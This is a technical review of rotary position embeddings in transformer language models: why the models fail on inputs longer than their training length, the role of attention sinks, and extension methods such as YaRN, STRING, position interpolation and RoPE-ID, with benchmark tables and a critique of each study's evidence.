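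The results show that the model doesn't need exact positions for every token. They are weaker evidence that the attention score is a sum of position and content. A shift of five places turns the slowest pair in these models by less than a thousandth of a radian, so the tests barely changed the pairs the explanation depends on. The same shift turns the fastest pair by up to 5 radians. The model may tolerate this because the fast pairs matter little for most tokens, or because the text contains enough redundant information to make up for some misplaced keys. A score in which position and content interact would also produce these results, as long as it changed slowly with distance.

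None of these tests moved a key to an untrained distance either. They concern errors within the trained range, which a longer input exceeds.

### Attention outputs under length extension

For longer inputs, Han and Ji turn to extension methods such as LM-Infinite, which replaces every distance beyond the training length with one inside it. They argue that the keys and values form a pool of content to which the head adds a position curve. If the distances look like those of a normal input, the head's output should look normal too, and later layers should be able to process it.

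To check this, they collected attention outputs from one layer and projected them onto a plane using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They then applied each of several queries to a window of keys and values as long as the training length, and traced how the output moved as the window slid along the text. The paths differed between queries but stayed within the cloud of normal outputs.

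The PCA plot is a weak test, because an output can look normal in two dimensions and be far from normal in the others. More importantly, an attention output is always a weighted average of value vectors. A head that attended to the wrong tokens would still average ordinary value vectors, and the result could easily fall inside the cloud. The plot can therefore show that later layers receive familiar-looking vectors, but not that those vectors contain the right information.

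The sliding window also changes which keys the query can attend to, but the distances always run from zero to the training length. The experiment so far supports the claim that these methods avoid unfamiliar outputs by keeping distances in range, but it does not show how the head would respond to a larger distance.

### RoPE as a multiplicative encoding

*Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies encodings by how position enters the attention score. T5 and ALiBi add a position term to the content match. RoPE multiplies the match in each pair of dimensions by a factor that depends on distance, so the same distance can affect different tokens differently.

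The experiments used six-layer transformers trained on two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to report the distance between two trigger words, which requires it to recognise the words and compare their positions. In the other, it had to count trigger words wherever they occurred. The comparison included multi-head latent attention (MLA), a DeepSeek design that applies rotation to only part of each query and key.

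| Encoding | Distance between triggers | Counting triggers |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 92.64% | 69.43% |
| MLA | 88.34% | 97.41% |
| NoPE | 3.51% | 77.69% |

RoPE was also more accurate on the distance task than ALiBi, T5-style biases and absolute encodings. Gu and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero. On the distance task, removing one particular head in the first layer of the RoPE model lowered accuracy by about 60%, and removing any other made almost no difference. A model with RoPE in only one or two heads solved the task nearly as well. In the MLA model, no single head was indispensable.

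Gu's results are compatible with Han and Ji's. RoPE always multiplies position and content, but the product is close to a sum if the keys share a large average and the pair of dimensions rotates only slightly. Training on ordinary text seems to produce many heads with such near-sums, while the distance task favors a head that uses the interaction between position and content. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so a correlation over all of them could stay near 0.95 even if a few relied on a strong interaction. Han and Ji give only one number for each fit, so those few heads would not be visible in their results.

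Gu and colleagues suspect that relying on one head contributes to RoPE's trouble with longer inputs, but they leave this for future work.

Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues agree in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (2025) that RoPE couples content and position, but they consider this a handicap. In their test, a model receives a string, a character in it and an offset, and must output the character at that offset from the given one. A model with RoPE reached 11% accuracy, and one with their alternative, PoPE, reached 95%. In PoPE, content determines only the lengths of the rotating arrows, and each frequency has a starting angle that is the same for all tokens.

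PoPE's success suggests that the harm comes from letting content change the starting angles, and thereby the distance at which a key scores highest. It doesn't support adding content and position, because PoPE still multiplies content by a function of distance. Heads of the kind Han and Ji describe already limit how much content changes the angles. For example, if the average key has length 10 and deviations from it have length 1, a key's angle varies by only about 0.1 radians to either side. In Gu's task, the model has to work out a distance, while in Gopalakrishnan's it has to find a token by content and then move by an offset that changes from one example to the next. This difference may be why RoPE does well on Gu's task and badly on Gopalakrishnan's.

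Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also trained language models on 1,024-token texts and tested them on up to 10,240 tokens. RoPE's perplexity rose sharply on the longer texts, while PoPE extrapolated better.

### An earlier split, of hidden states

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, had used a similar decomposition on the vectors that pass from layer to layer. At each layer, they averaged the vectors at the same position across many texts to get a position component, and averaged each text across its positions to get a context component. Subtracting both components and the overall mean left the residual. Han and Ji's two-part fit has the same structure, with distances and keys in place of positions and texts, but it splits scores rather than vectors.

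Such averages can be computed for any data, so the evidence is the size of each component. In GPT-2, which adds learned position vectors to its input, the size of the position component relative to the centred vectors was 0.84 on web text. In Llama 2, which uses RoPE, it was 0.14. Song and Zhong also report that the position and context components point in nearly perpendicular directions. This description fits GPT-2 better than Llama 2, because the average cosine similarity between the two components was 0.05 in GPT-2 and 0.19 in Llama 2. Random directions would give about 0.1.

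The small position component in Llama 2 is consistent with another experiment by Gu and colleagues. They added absolute position vectors to the input of a RoPE model and removed them at different layers. After the second layer, removing them did no more damage than removing random vectors of the same length. The sum of position and content in Llama's attention scores therefore arises mainly when attention compares queries and keys, and the hidden states are unlikely to contain the two as separate components.

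Song and Zhong found that the residual was not negligible and contained information about individual tokens. Their context component is an average over a whole text, so it reflects the topic more than any particular word. A head that has to retrieve one fact depends on the token information in the residual.

### Past the training length

The theorem covers only distances within the training length. The table continues the earlier example, with deviations along the same line as the average key, to show what happens if the same pair keeps rotating beyond that length.

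| Input length | Total rotation (radians) | Range of position part | Spread of content part | Largest interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training length | 0.5 | 1.22 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Twice | 1.0 | 4.60 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Four times | 2.0 | 14.16 | 2 | 1.42 |

At four times the training length, the position part is 14 points higher for the most distant tokens than for the nearest, before division by $\sqrt d$. Within the training length, this difference was never more than 1.22. The content match also changes. Once the pair has turned by more than a quarter circle, at about 3.1 times the training length, the effect of a deviation changes sign, so a key that scores above average nearby scores below average far away.

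If distances and deviations are spread evenly, the best-fitting sum of a position part and a content part would still have a correlation of 0.998 with the true scores at four times the training length, because the position part accounts for nearly all of the variation. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a head can still match content at untrained distances.

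## What breaks when Llama 3 reads past its training length

In the last example, a slow rotary pair gave distant tokens ever higher scores as it turned beyond its trained range. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how such rotation affects three open models: Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, with training lengths of about 8,000 tokens, and OLMo 7B, with about 2,000. They argue that the models fail on long inputs because the rising scores draw attention away from the attention sink, usually the first token. Their measurements fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

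### Opposing clusters and a short first key

Wertheimer and colleagues found that, before rotation, a head's keys point in nearly the same direction, and so do its queries. The average cosine between two keys, or between two queries, is generally close to 1, while the average between a query and a key is slightly negative. The two clusters therefore lie on different sides of the origin, though not directly opposite each other, and a typical score is below zero.

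In Llama 3, the first principal component, measured from the origin, accounts for over 75% of the variance of these clusters on average, ranging from about half to nearly all in individual heads. It is the same kind of common component as the carrier in Singh's one-head model.

The first token's key is much shorter than the others, so its attention score, the dot product with the query, is close to zero for any query. When the other tokens' scores are negative, the first token has the highest score and gets most of the attention by default. For example, if the first token scores 0 and the other 8,191 tokens score −10.4 each, the first token gets 80% of the attention. A token that matches the query needs a score of only about zero to get a similar share.

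Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, also found that the first key in Llama 3 8B is short, but that its cosine with the queries is unusually large. This suggests that the sink attracts attention partly because its key points towards the queries, not only because the key is short. The alignment matters on long inputs because rotation can turn an aligned key away from the query, whereas it can hardly change the score of a very short key.

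### What the sink does

Softmax weights add up to one, so a head must always attend to something. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging across layers blurs the differences between tokens. Xiangming Gu and colleagues found that the first token has a short value vector, which makes it a suitable sink because attending to it adds little to the output.

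In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to make chatbots run indefinitely while storing the keys and values of only a fixed number of tokens. Their tests showed how much models depend on sinks. They ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. When the model kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

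The resulting method, StreamingLLM, renumbers the stored tokens so that the distance between any two never exceeds the size of the store. With this method, several models maintained stable perplexity over 4 million tokens, but they could not retrieve anything from the discarded text.

The deletion experiment shows that Llama 2 depends on its first tokens. If a sink holds 80% of a head's attention weight, deleting it multiplies every other weight by five. But every distance in this experiment was within the trained range, so it cannot show that untrained distances harm the model by disrupting the sink.

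*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) later examined why the first token becomes a sink by running five models on 64-token texts without the usual beginning-of-text marker. It counted the heads that gave a token more than 30% of the attention on average. In Llama 3.2 3B, rotating the first key as if it were at a random later position only lowered the share of such heads from 92% to 91%.

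A later experiment forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, as the causal mask forces the first token to do. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of heads that used this token as a sink rose from 0.1% to 74%. It rose in the other four models too, though much less in Mistral 7B. A token that attends only to itself can therefore become a sink without any change in rotation. The first experiment moved the key by at most 63 places, so it provides little evidence about whether a sink survives at distances of tens of thousands of tokens.

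### Past 8,192 tokens

Before rotation, the clusters keep roughly the same shape at every length. RoPE spreads out even identical keys as the text gets longer. Within the training length, the clusters spread only moderately, and the average cosine between queries and keys is even more negative after rotation than before, which strengthens the attention sink. Past the training length, this cosine starts to rise in all three models.

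Wertheimer and colleagues also measured the spread with the stable rank. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the keys of one head, and $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are its singular values, then

$$\operatorname{srank}(X)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank is the reciprocal of the first component's share, so a share of 75% corresponds to a stable rank of 1.33. In Llama 3, the stable rank of the rotated keys rises steadily with input length. The first singular value shrinks slowly within the training length and faster beyond it. In a two-dimensional plot of one head at 65,536 tokens, the query and key clusters overlap completely.

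A theorem explains the direction of this trend. It assumes that all keys of a head lie along exactly one line before rotation, and that their lengths do not fluctuate too erratically along the text. As the input grows without limit, rotation then multiplies the stable rank by

$$\frac{2}{\max_f p_f},$$

where $p_f$ is the share of the keys' squared length in rotary pair $f$. If one pair holds all of it, the keys spread evenly around a circle and the stable rank doubles. If all 64 pairs in a Llama 3 head hold equal shares, the keys spread over all 128 dimensions and the stable rank grows 128-fold.

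The single-line assumption is a fair approximation for heads where the first component accounts for nearly all the variance, but a poor one where it accounts for half. The theorem also does not establish when the clusters begin to overlap. By the frequency formula, 29 of Llama 3's 64 pairs do not complete a turn within 8,192 tokens, and 18 still have not at 65,536, so the clusters at that length are far from the limit the theorem describes.

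The sink's share of attention varies widely within the training length but shows no downward trend. Beyond 8,192 tokens, it falls sharply and approaches zero as the input grows, while each query's highest score across all keys rises. Wertheimer and colleagues found that both quantities stayed roughly constant when computed from the queries and keys before rotation.

The unrotated figures suggest that dilution is not the main cause, because the same number of tokens compete for attention with and without rotation. Dilution alone can still have a sizeable effect. In the earlier example, lengthening the input to 65,536 tokens while keeping every other token's score at −10.4 lowers the first token's share from 80% to 33%. If 1% of the other tokens then rise to a score of zero, the first token's share drops to 0.15%.

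### Cause or symptom

The comparison with unrotated keys uses figures from a single run of the unmodified model, taken before and after it applied RoPE. The model never used the unrotated scores, so the comparison is not an intervention. Wertheimer and colleagues chose this method because switching RoPE off would have disrupted every later layer.

The evidence from long inputs consists of trends that change direction near the training length. Untrained angles could cause the clusters to overlap, the sink to lose attention and the model to fail, even if the sink's loss of attention doesn't cause the failure. A head that gives high scores to irrelevant distant tokens may also miss the right token, and restoring the sink would not necessarily fix that. Wertheimer and colleagues did not test this directly by holding the first token's attention at its usual level in Llama 3 on a long input and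 checking whether retrieval recovers.

Models that need no sink offer indirect evidence. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads with a learned gate that can shrink their output towards zero. In one comparison, the gate lowered the first token's average share of attention from 47% to 5%. In another, models trained on inputs of 32,000 tokens scored about the same on RULER at that length, 79.77 with the gate and 79.50 without it.

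The researchers then extended both models to 128,000 tokens using YaRN, a method that rescales RoPE's frequencies. At that length, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated one 31.65. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly to changed rotations. That fits Wertheimer's account, but a gate can also suppress the output of a head that attends to the wrong tokens, whether or not a lost sink caused the error. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that gating improves extrapolation across several architectures, but that the mechanism is poorly understood.

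According to MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, OpenAI's gpt-oss models use another substitute, a learned number in each head's softmax that absorbs attention but belongs to no token. Rotation cannot change this number, but it can still raise tokens' scores above it.

### RoPE-ID

Wertheimer and colleagues derive two conditions for handling inputs longer than those in training. The query and key clusters must stay partly separated at every length, and their overlap must peak within the training length, so that longer inputs never produce more overlap than occurred in training.

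Partial rotation meets the first condition because the unrotated pairs give the same content match at every distance. With ordinary frequencies, however, the slowly rotating pairs still reach new angles. Rotating all pairs quickly meets the second condition, but then the clusters disperse completely.

Their proposed encoding, RoPE-ID, combines the two. It rotates half of each head's coordinates, with periods from 32 to 2,048 tokens, and leaves the other half unrotated. The slowest rotating pair therefore completes two turns within the training length of 4,096 tokens. To counter dilution, RoPE-ID also multiplies the scores on inputs of $n>4{,}096$ tokens by

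$$\left(1+0.1\ln\frac{n}{4096}\right)^2,$$

which is about 1.30 at 16,384 tokens.

The researchers trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens of text, then tested them on RULER and on 14 English tasks from LongBench, including question answering, summarization and code completion. The table gives average scores at 4,096 and 16,384 tokens.

| Encoding | RULER, 1B | RULER, 3B | LongBench, 1B | LongBench, 3B |
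|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 39.72 → 0.03 | 46.19 → 0.01 | 14.61 → 8.73 | 18.62 → 10.42 |
| RoPE on half the coordinates | 43.07 → 0 | 51.28 → 0.03 | 15.38 → 8.86 | 19.42 → 10.62 |
| Fast rotation on all | 16.04 → 2.37 | 28.02 → 5.14 | 11.80 → 11.04 | 14.19 → 13.78 |
| YaRN | 40.24 → 30.25 | 43.90 → 40.14 | 14.84 → 14.09 | 15.87 → 19.63 |
| RoPE-ID | 39.15 → 30.83 | 44.86 → 42.00 | 15.83 → 15.80 | 15.92 → 17.94 |

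RoPE-ID works about as well as YaRN, even though YaRN was given the final input length in advance. On LongBench, YaRN scored higher at 3 billion parameters and RoPE-ID scored higher at 1 billion. All the LongBench scores are low, as expected for small models with little training.

Much of RoPE-ID's success on long inputs comes from the score multiplier. Without it, RULER scores at 16,384 tokens fell by about half, to 14.29 and 21.95. Familiar angles and separated clusters are therefore not enough, and dilution remains a separate problem.

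The results also do not isolate the sink's role. RoPE-ID could beat ordinary RoPE solely because it never reaches an untrained angle. Rotating all coordinates fast also avoids untrained angles, but at 1 billion parameters that method lost 85% of its RULER score, while RoPE-ID without the multiplier lost 63%. The unrotated coordinates evidently help, but possibly by preserving content matches rather than by protecting the sink.

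Further tests at 1 billion parameters show how sensitive the design is:

- **Share of coordinates rotated.** Rotating a quarter gave 36.41 on RULER at 16,384 tokens, better than the 30.83 for half. Rotating an eighth gave the best score at 4,096 tokens, 46.30, but only 2.18 at 16,384. Wertheimer and colleagues suspect that a model with too few rotating pairs infers position from gradual changes in its internal vectors, which do not continue in the same way on longer inputs.
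- **Slowest rotation.** Letting the slowest pair complete one turn within the training length instead of two lowered the score at 16,384 tokens to 16.07. HoPE, a similar partial rotation, uses about this slower setting. Covering every angle once is apparently not enough, perhaps because the largest distances are so rare in training.

The researchers also trained the 1-billion-parameter models further on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, RoPE-ID scored 19.78 on RULER and YaRN scored 12.25. Combining RoPE-ID with YaRN-style rescaling scored 29.23, which suggests that the two methods address partly different problems.

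### Rotations that accumulate along the text

With RoPE, every token adds the same fixed angle to a rotary pair. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (Godavarti, 2026) instead lets each token add its own angle, so the rotation between two tokens is the sum of the angles added between them. In one version, these angles are random numbers between $-\omega_f$ and $\omega_f$, where $\omega_f$ is the pair's usual RoPE frequency. In another, the model learns angles for each token in its vocabulary.

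Independent random steps soon make the direction of a distant key unpredictable. After $n$ steps, the average cosine in pair $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos\Theta_n]=\left(\frac{\sin\omega_f}{\omega_f}\right)^n.$$

For the fastest pair, with $\omega_f=1$, this falls to about 0.03 after 20 tokens. Nearby keys can still align with the query, but distant ones match it only by chance. The distance at which this happens does not depend on the input length. If training inputs were longer than that distance, a longer input only adds more scrambled keys like those in training.

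Godavarti trained 16-layer models on 512-token texts and measured their perplexity on up to 65,536 tokens. Some versions also rotated the value vectors.

| Encoding | 512 tokens | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 23.54 | 223.88 | 600.53 | 905.18 |
| RoPE, values also rotated | 23.17 | 127.81 | 306.73 | 485.66 |
| Random steps | 24.19 | 25.90 | 70.63 | 181.27 |
| Random steps, values also rotated | 24.18 | 22.58 | 27.54 | 38.54 |
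| Learned steps | 23.56 | 22.56 | 38.93 | 139.63 |
| Learned steps, values also rotated | 23.60 | 22.82 | 37.58 | 102.53 |
| ALiBi | 23.87 | 21.75 | 23.19 | 22.84 |

Accumulated rotations delay the failure but do not prevent it. Godavarti proves that no rotation can, as long as attention uses an ordinary softmax over all tokens and scores stay within fixed limits. If scores lie between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, then $M$ distant tokens together take at least

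$$\frac{M}{M+Ke^{2\lambda}}$$

of the weight from $K$ nearby ones. With ten nearby tokens and $\lambda=5$, this minimum is 0.2% at 512 tokens and 23% at 65,536. ALiBi escapes the limit because its distance penalty grows without bound.

Rotating the values reduces the harm from the attention weight that distant tokens still receive. The values of distant tokens may share a component, which adds up in an ordinary weighted average. If each value has a different random rotation, these shared components largely cancel.

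Most pairs in the random model turn too slowly to scramble distant keys, although the analysis assumes that every pair does. Of the 48 pairs in each head, only nine have an average cosine below 0.05 after 512 steps. The slow pairs probably help because random steps partly cancel, so the typical angle grows with the square root of distance. When distance grows 128-fold, the typical angle grows only about 11-fold. With ordinary RoPE, the slowest pair turns by about 0.06 radians over 512 tokens and 7.9 over 65,536. With random steps, its typical angle is only about 0.02 radians at 65,536 tokens. The slowest pairs are effectively unrotated, as half the coordinates are in RoPE-ID. This argument may not apply to learned steps, because their average need not be zero.

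The two papers seem to conflict on whether scrambling distant keys is harmful. In Llama 3, it raises typical scores from below zero to around zero, where they compete with the sink for attention. In Godavarti's analysis, a score around zero is low because the relevant nearby tokens score close to one. Both can be right if training explains the difference. Godavarti's models could adapt to scrambled keys within 512 tokens, while such overlap occurred in Llama 3 only past its training length. However, Godavarti did not measure sinks or clusters and trained each version only once. The tests measured only perplexity, not retrieval.

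## Mapping long distances onto trained ones

RoPE-ID and accumulated rotations help only models trained with them from the start. Developers more often want to extend an already trained RoPE model to longer inputs, so they change the distances it uses to compute attention. Some methods cap large distances or replace them with smaller ones, while others compress all distances by a common factor.

### A ceiling on distance

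Chi Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, extended several models without further training. With their method, each token attends only to the first few tokens of the input and to the latest $L$ tokens, where $L$ is the training length. The first tokens may lie millions of places back, so the method computes every attention score at the distance

$$\Delta'=\min(\Delta,L).$$

This ceiling affects only the first tokens, because all other visible tokens are within the trained range. Keeping 5 to 100 of them worked about equally well. Keeping none made the model perform much worse, as in the StreamingLLM experiments.

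LLaMA 7B, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, needed both parts of the method on scientific papers of 8,000 tokens. Its predictions got steadily worse with only the ceiling, as one would expect from dilution, and collapsed just past the training length with only the restricted attention.

That collapse is evidence on whether attention sinks matter for long inputs. With restricted attention, only the first few tokens are at untrained distances, so the rotation of a few keys is enough to ruin the model's predictions. Correcting that rotation restores them. The work on Llama 3 lacked this kind of intervention, although the intervention doesn't show whether the sink had received too little attention or too much.

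In the longest test, Chi Han and colleagues joined randomly drawn papers into a text of 200 million tokens and ran Llama 2 on it. The average loss per token stayed roughly level. This shows that the model keeps producing sensible predictions, but not that it uses the distant text. Each of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B can pass information forward by at most 4,096 tokens, so the last prediction can depend only on the first few tokens and about the last 131,000, which make up less than 0.1% of the text. The papers were also unrelated, so remembering earlier ones would hardly have helped.

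For retrieval, Chi Han and colleagues added an option that lets heads in the higher layers also attend to the five highest-scoring tokens from the middle of the text, at an assumed distance of $L/2$. They tested it on finding a passkey in texts of up to 16,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, Llama 2 with this option found 79% of the passkeys, compared with 27% when given only the latest 4,096 tokens and none without modification. The gain over using only the latest tokens was much smaller on questions about research papers, where the score rose from 30.1 to 31.3.

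### Rare distances within the training length

Many models also struggle with large distances inside their training length. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, attribute this to how seldom such distances occur in training. Across a corpus of texts with lengths $\ell$, the number of times the distance $\Delta$ occurs is

$$f(\Delta)=\sum_{\text{texts}}\max(\ell-\Delta,\,0).$$

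When SlimPajama, a widely used training corpus, is cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens, distances between tokens of 1,024 or more make up less than 20% of the total, and those of 1,536 or more make up less than 5%. Even if every piece were full length, the shares would be only 25% and 6%, so collecting longer texts cannot remove the imbalance.

To test whether the rarity of a distance in training matters, An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on texts of up to 2,048 tokens and one on texts of up to 4,096. After every 10 billion training tokens, they measured the longest input in which each model could still find at least two of four planted numbers. The 4,096-token model reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. By the time each model reached 1,280 tokens, the distance 1,280 had occurred about 100 billion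 times in its training. The number of occurrences predicted the usable length better than the training length did. But training that includes a distance more often also includes more examples of useful information at that distance, so the experiment can't show whether the models were limited by unfamiliar rotations or by too little training in using information that far away.

Their remedy, STRING, replaces rare distances with common ones in a finished model. Tokens less than $S$ places back keep their true distance, and the rest move closer:

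$$\Delta'=\begin{cases}\Delta & \text{if } \Delta<S,\\ \Delta-S+W & \text{if } \Delta\ge S.\end{cases}$$

The small constant $W$ keeps the moved tokens from having the same distances as the most recent ones. In a nine-token input with $S=3$ and $W=0$, the distances from the last token would be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 instead of 8 down to 0. An and colleagues set $S$ to a third of the training length and $W$ to 128. For Llama 3.1, with a training length of 131,072 tokens, a token 120,000 places back then gets the rotation for a distance of 76,437. No distance exceeds about 87,500, just below the 90,000 or so at which the 8-billion-parameter version began to miss planted numbers.

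The table shows average scores with and without STRING. InfiniteBench is a set of long-input tasks that includes questions about books, dialogue and code.

| Test | Model | Ordinary distances | STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four planted numbers | Average of seven models | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| RULER, 128K tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| RULER, 128K tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| RULER, 128K tokens | Qwen2 72B | 53.7 | 84.6 |
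| InfiniteBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4 | 52.5 |
| InfiniteBench | Llama 3.1 70B | 45.3 | 56.9 |

The InfiniteBench gains are uneven. The 70B model's average score across nine tasks rose by 11.6 points, and about 8 of those points came from one task, looking up a value by its key, where the score rose from 2 to 76.

Since STRING changes only the distances, these gains are good evidence that the largest distances were limiting the models' performance, but weaker evidence that rarity was the reason. An and colleagues also used five existing extension methods to fit the input into the first two thirds of the trained range. On the planted numbers, these methods averaged between 67.3 and 73.1, little better than ordinary distances. Avoiding rare distances is evidently not enough, and the choice of replacements matters too. STRING may do better because it keeps neighbouring tokens exactly one step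 apart, except at the cut.

STRING disturbs the order of tokens. In Llama 3.1, a token 44,000 places back appears to be 437 places back, closer than a token whose true distance is 10,000. Retrieval can still work because the content identifies the target. The 70B model's score on following chains of variable assignments rose from 59.2 to 95.6, even though that task might seem more vulnerable to changes in order.

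### Dividing every frequency by the same factor

Position interpolation keeps all tokens in order. For an input $s$ times the training length, it divides every position by $s$, which for RoPE is the same as dividing every frequency by $s$. With a training length of 2,048 and $s=4$, a token at position 8,000 gets the angles of position 2,000, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart.

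*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested position interpolation on LLaMA 7B. The original model had a perplexity of 7.20 on books at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. With fourfold interpolation, perplexity at 8,192 tokens was below 20 before any further training and 6.95 after 1,000 training steps. Training on 8,192-token inputs without interpolation was far less effective. After 10,000 steps, the model trained this way had a perplexity of 7.21 at 2,048 tokens and 7.69 at 8,192, so the extra text made its predictions worse.

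To explain why untrained distances are so harmful, Chen and colleagues fitted RoPE's score formula to random values between −1 and 1 at distances of up to 2,048. Beyond that distance, the fitted curve sometimes exceeded 8,000. Fitting without limits on the coefficients makes such extremes more likely, and the researchers note that a suitable penalty on large coefficients keeps the curve at ordinary size. As with Singh's linear attention, the example shows what the formula can produce, but a trained model need not behave this way.

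They also prove upper bounds and conclude that the one for interpolation is about 600 times smaller than the one for extrapolation. This overstates the difference because the extrapolation bound is loose. LLaMA 7B has 64 rotary pairs per head, and no cosine exceeds one, so a score before scaling cannot exceed 64 times the most a single pair can contribute. The extrapolation bound allows at least 256 times that amount.

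### Treating fast and slow pairs differently

Position interpolation also slows the fast pairs, although these have already passed through all their angles in training. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, avoid this by treating each pair according to $r$, the number of turns it completes within the training length. The new frequency is

$$\omega'=\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{s}+\gamma\right)\omega,\qquad \gamma=\begin{cases}0 & r<1,\\ \dfrac{r-1}{31} & 1\le r\le 32,\\ 1 & r>32.\end{cases}$$

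In Llama 2, this leaves the 21 fastest pairs unchanged, divides the frequencies of the 18 slowest by $s$, and slows the 25 in between by a factor that grows gradually from the faster pairs to the slower ones. Raising RoPE's base has a similar effect, since it slows the slow pairs most.

In *Beyond Real*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out that if a slow pair makes less than half a turn in training, the sine of its angle is never negative. Some products of query and key coordinates are therefore always multiplied by a value of the same sign during training, and a longer input that takes the pair past half a turn reverses that sign. To remedy this, they train each head alongside a copy whose queries start a quarter turn away. Together, the two heads cover all sine and cosine values once the pair makes more than half a turn in training.

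YaRN also sharpens the softmax by multiplying the attention scores by $(1+0.1\ln s)^2$, as RoPE-ID does. This multiplier is 1.63 for $s=16$. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) points out that it grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the input length.

In the earlier example, a token scores 10 points above all others, and its weight falls from 84% to 25% when the input grows from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens. Multiplying the scores by 1.28 would restore the 84%, and multiplying them by 1.63 would raise the weight to 99%. Peng and colleagues chose the values in the formula that gave LLaMA models the lowest perplexity, and did not derive the formula from a calculation like this one.

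*Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) attributes the benefit to lower attention entropy, a measure of how evenly a head spreads its weight. However, it reports a steady rise in entropy only in the first two layers, so diluted attention may not be the whole explanation.

The next table shows how each part of YaRN affects the perplexity of LLaMA 7B on ten mathematical documents. The unmodified model scores 4.05 at its training length of 2,048 tokens. The first four result columns are for models without further training, and the last two are for models trained for another 400 steps.

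| Method | s=4, 2,048 tokens | s=4, 8,192 | s=16, 2,048 | s=16, 32,768 | s=16 trained, 2,048 | s=16 trained, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 7.09 | 6.18 | >100 | >100 | 5.70 | 3.57 |
| YaRN frequencies only | 4.39 | 4.11 | 6.04 | >10 | 4.14 | 2.81 |
| Full YaRN | 4.19 | 3.65 | 4.61 | 3.45 | 4.19 | 2.77 |

Leaving the fast pairs unchanged helps in every case. Sharpening the softmax matters most when the model gets no further training, because it keeps the sixteenfold extension from failing. After 400 steps of further training, it makes almost no difference, presumably because the model has learned to raise its attention scores.

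Extending Llama 2 7B let it handle longer texts, but it still failed beyond the new limit. With $s=16$, which covers 65,536 tokens, perplexity was 2.42 at that length and above 10 at 131,072. Peng and colleagues then trained the model for another 200 steps with $s=32$, still on texts of 65,536 tokens, and perplexity at 131,072 was 2.37. The model could therefore handle texts longer than those it was trained on, as long as the slow pairs stayed within the range of angles covered in training.

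Extending a model's context window can make it perform worse on short inputs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, the original LLaMA 7B scored 35.7%. After a sixteenfold extension and 400 training steps, it scored 25.9% with position interpolation, 32.7% with YaRN's frequencies alone and 30.0% with full YaRN. Llama 2 lost much less, dropping from 43.8% to 42.5%.

### Range and resolution

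Xinyi Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, offer a theory of when stretching should work. They measure how well a rotary pair with frequency $\omega$ distinguishes a distance $\Delta$ from zero by its contrast,

$$C(\Delta)=1-\cos(\omega\Delta).$$

Contrast rises from 0 to 2 as the pair makes its first half turn, which takes $\pi/\omega$ tokens. This distance is the pair's range. Beyond it, contrast falls again, so a far token can look like a near one. The pair's resolution is the distance at which contrast first reaches a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 0.5, the resolution is $\pi/(3\omega)$ tokens. A slower pair has a longer range but separates nearby positions less well.

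Suppose the information useful for a prediction lies up to $W$ tokens back. A pair covers all of it if $\omega\le\pi/W$. Within that limit, raising the frequency increases the contrast at every distance up to $W$, so the best frequency is

$$\omega^*=\frac{\pi}{W}.$$

For $W=1{,}024$, this is 0.00307 radians per token. Stretching the pair fourfold lowers the rate to 0.00077 and extends the range to 4,096 tokens. It also increases the distance needed for a contrast of 0.5 from 341 to 1,365 tokens.

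| Actual distance | Contrast before stretching | Contrast after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| 2,048 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Stretching works perfectly if the useful distances also grow fourfold. Information that was 256 tokens back is then 1,024 back and keeps the same contrast, and the new best frequency, $\pi/4{,}096$, equals the stretched one. If the information stays 256 tokens back, its contrast drops by a factor of 15.

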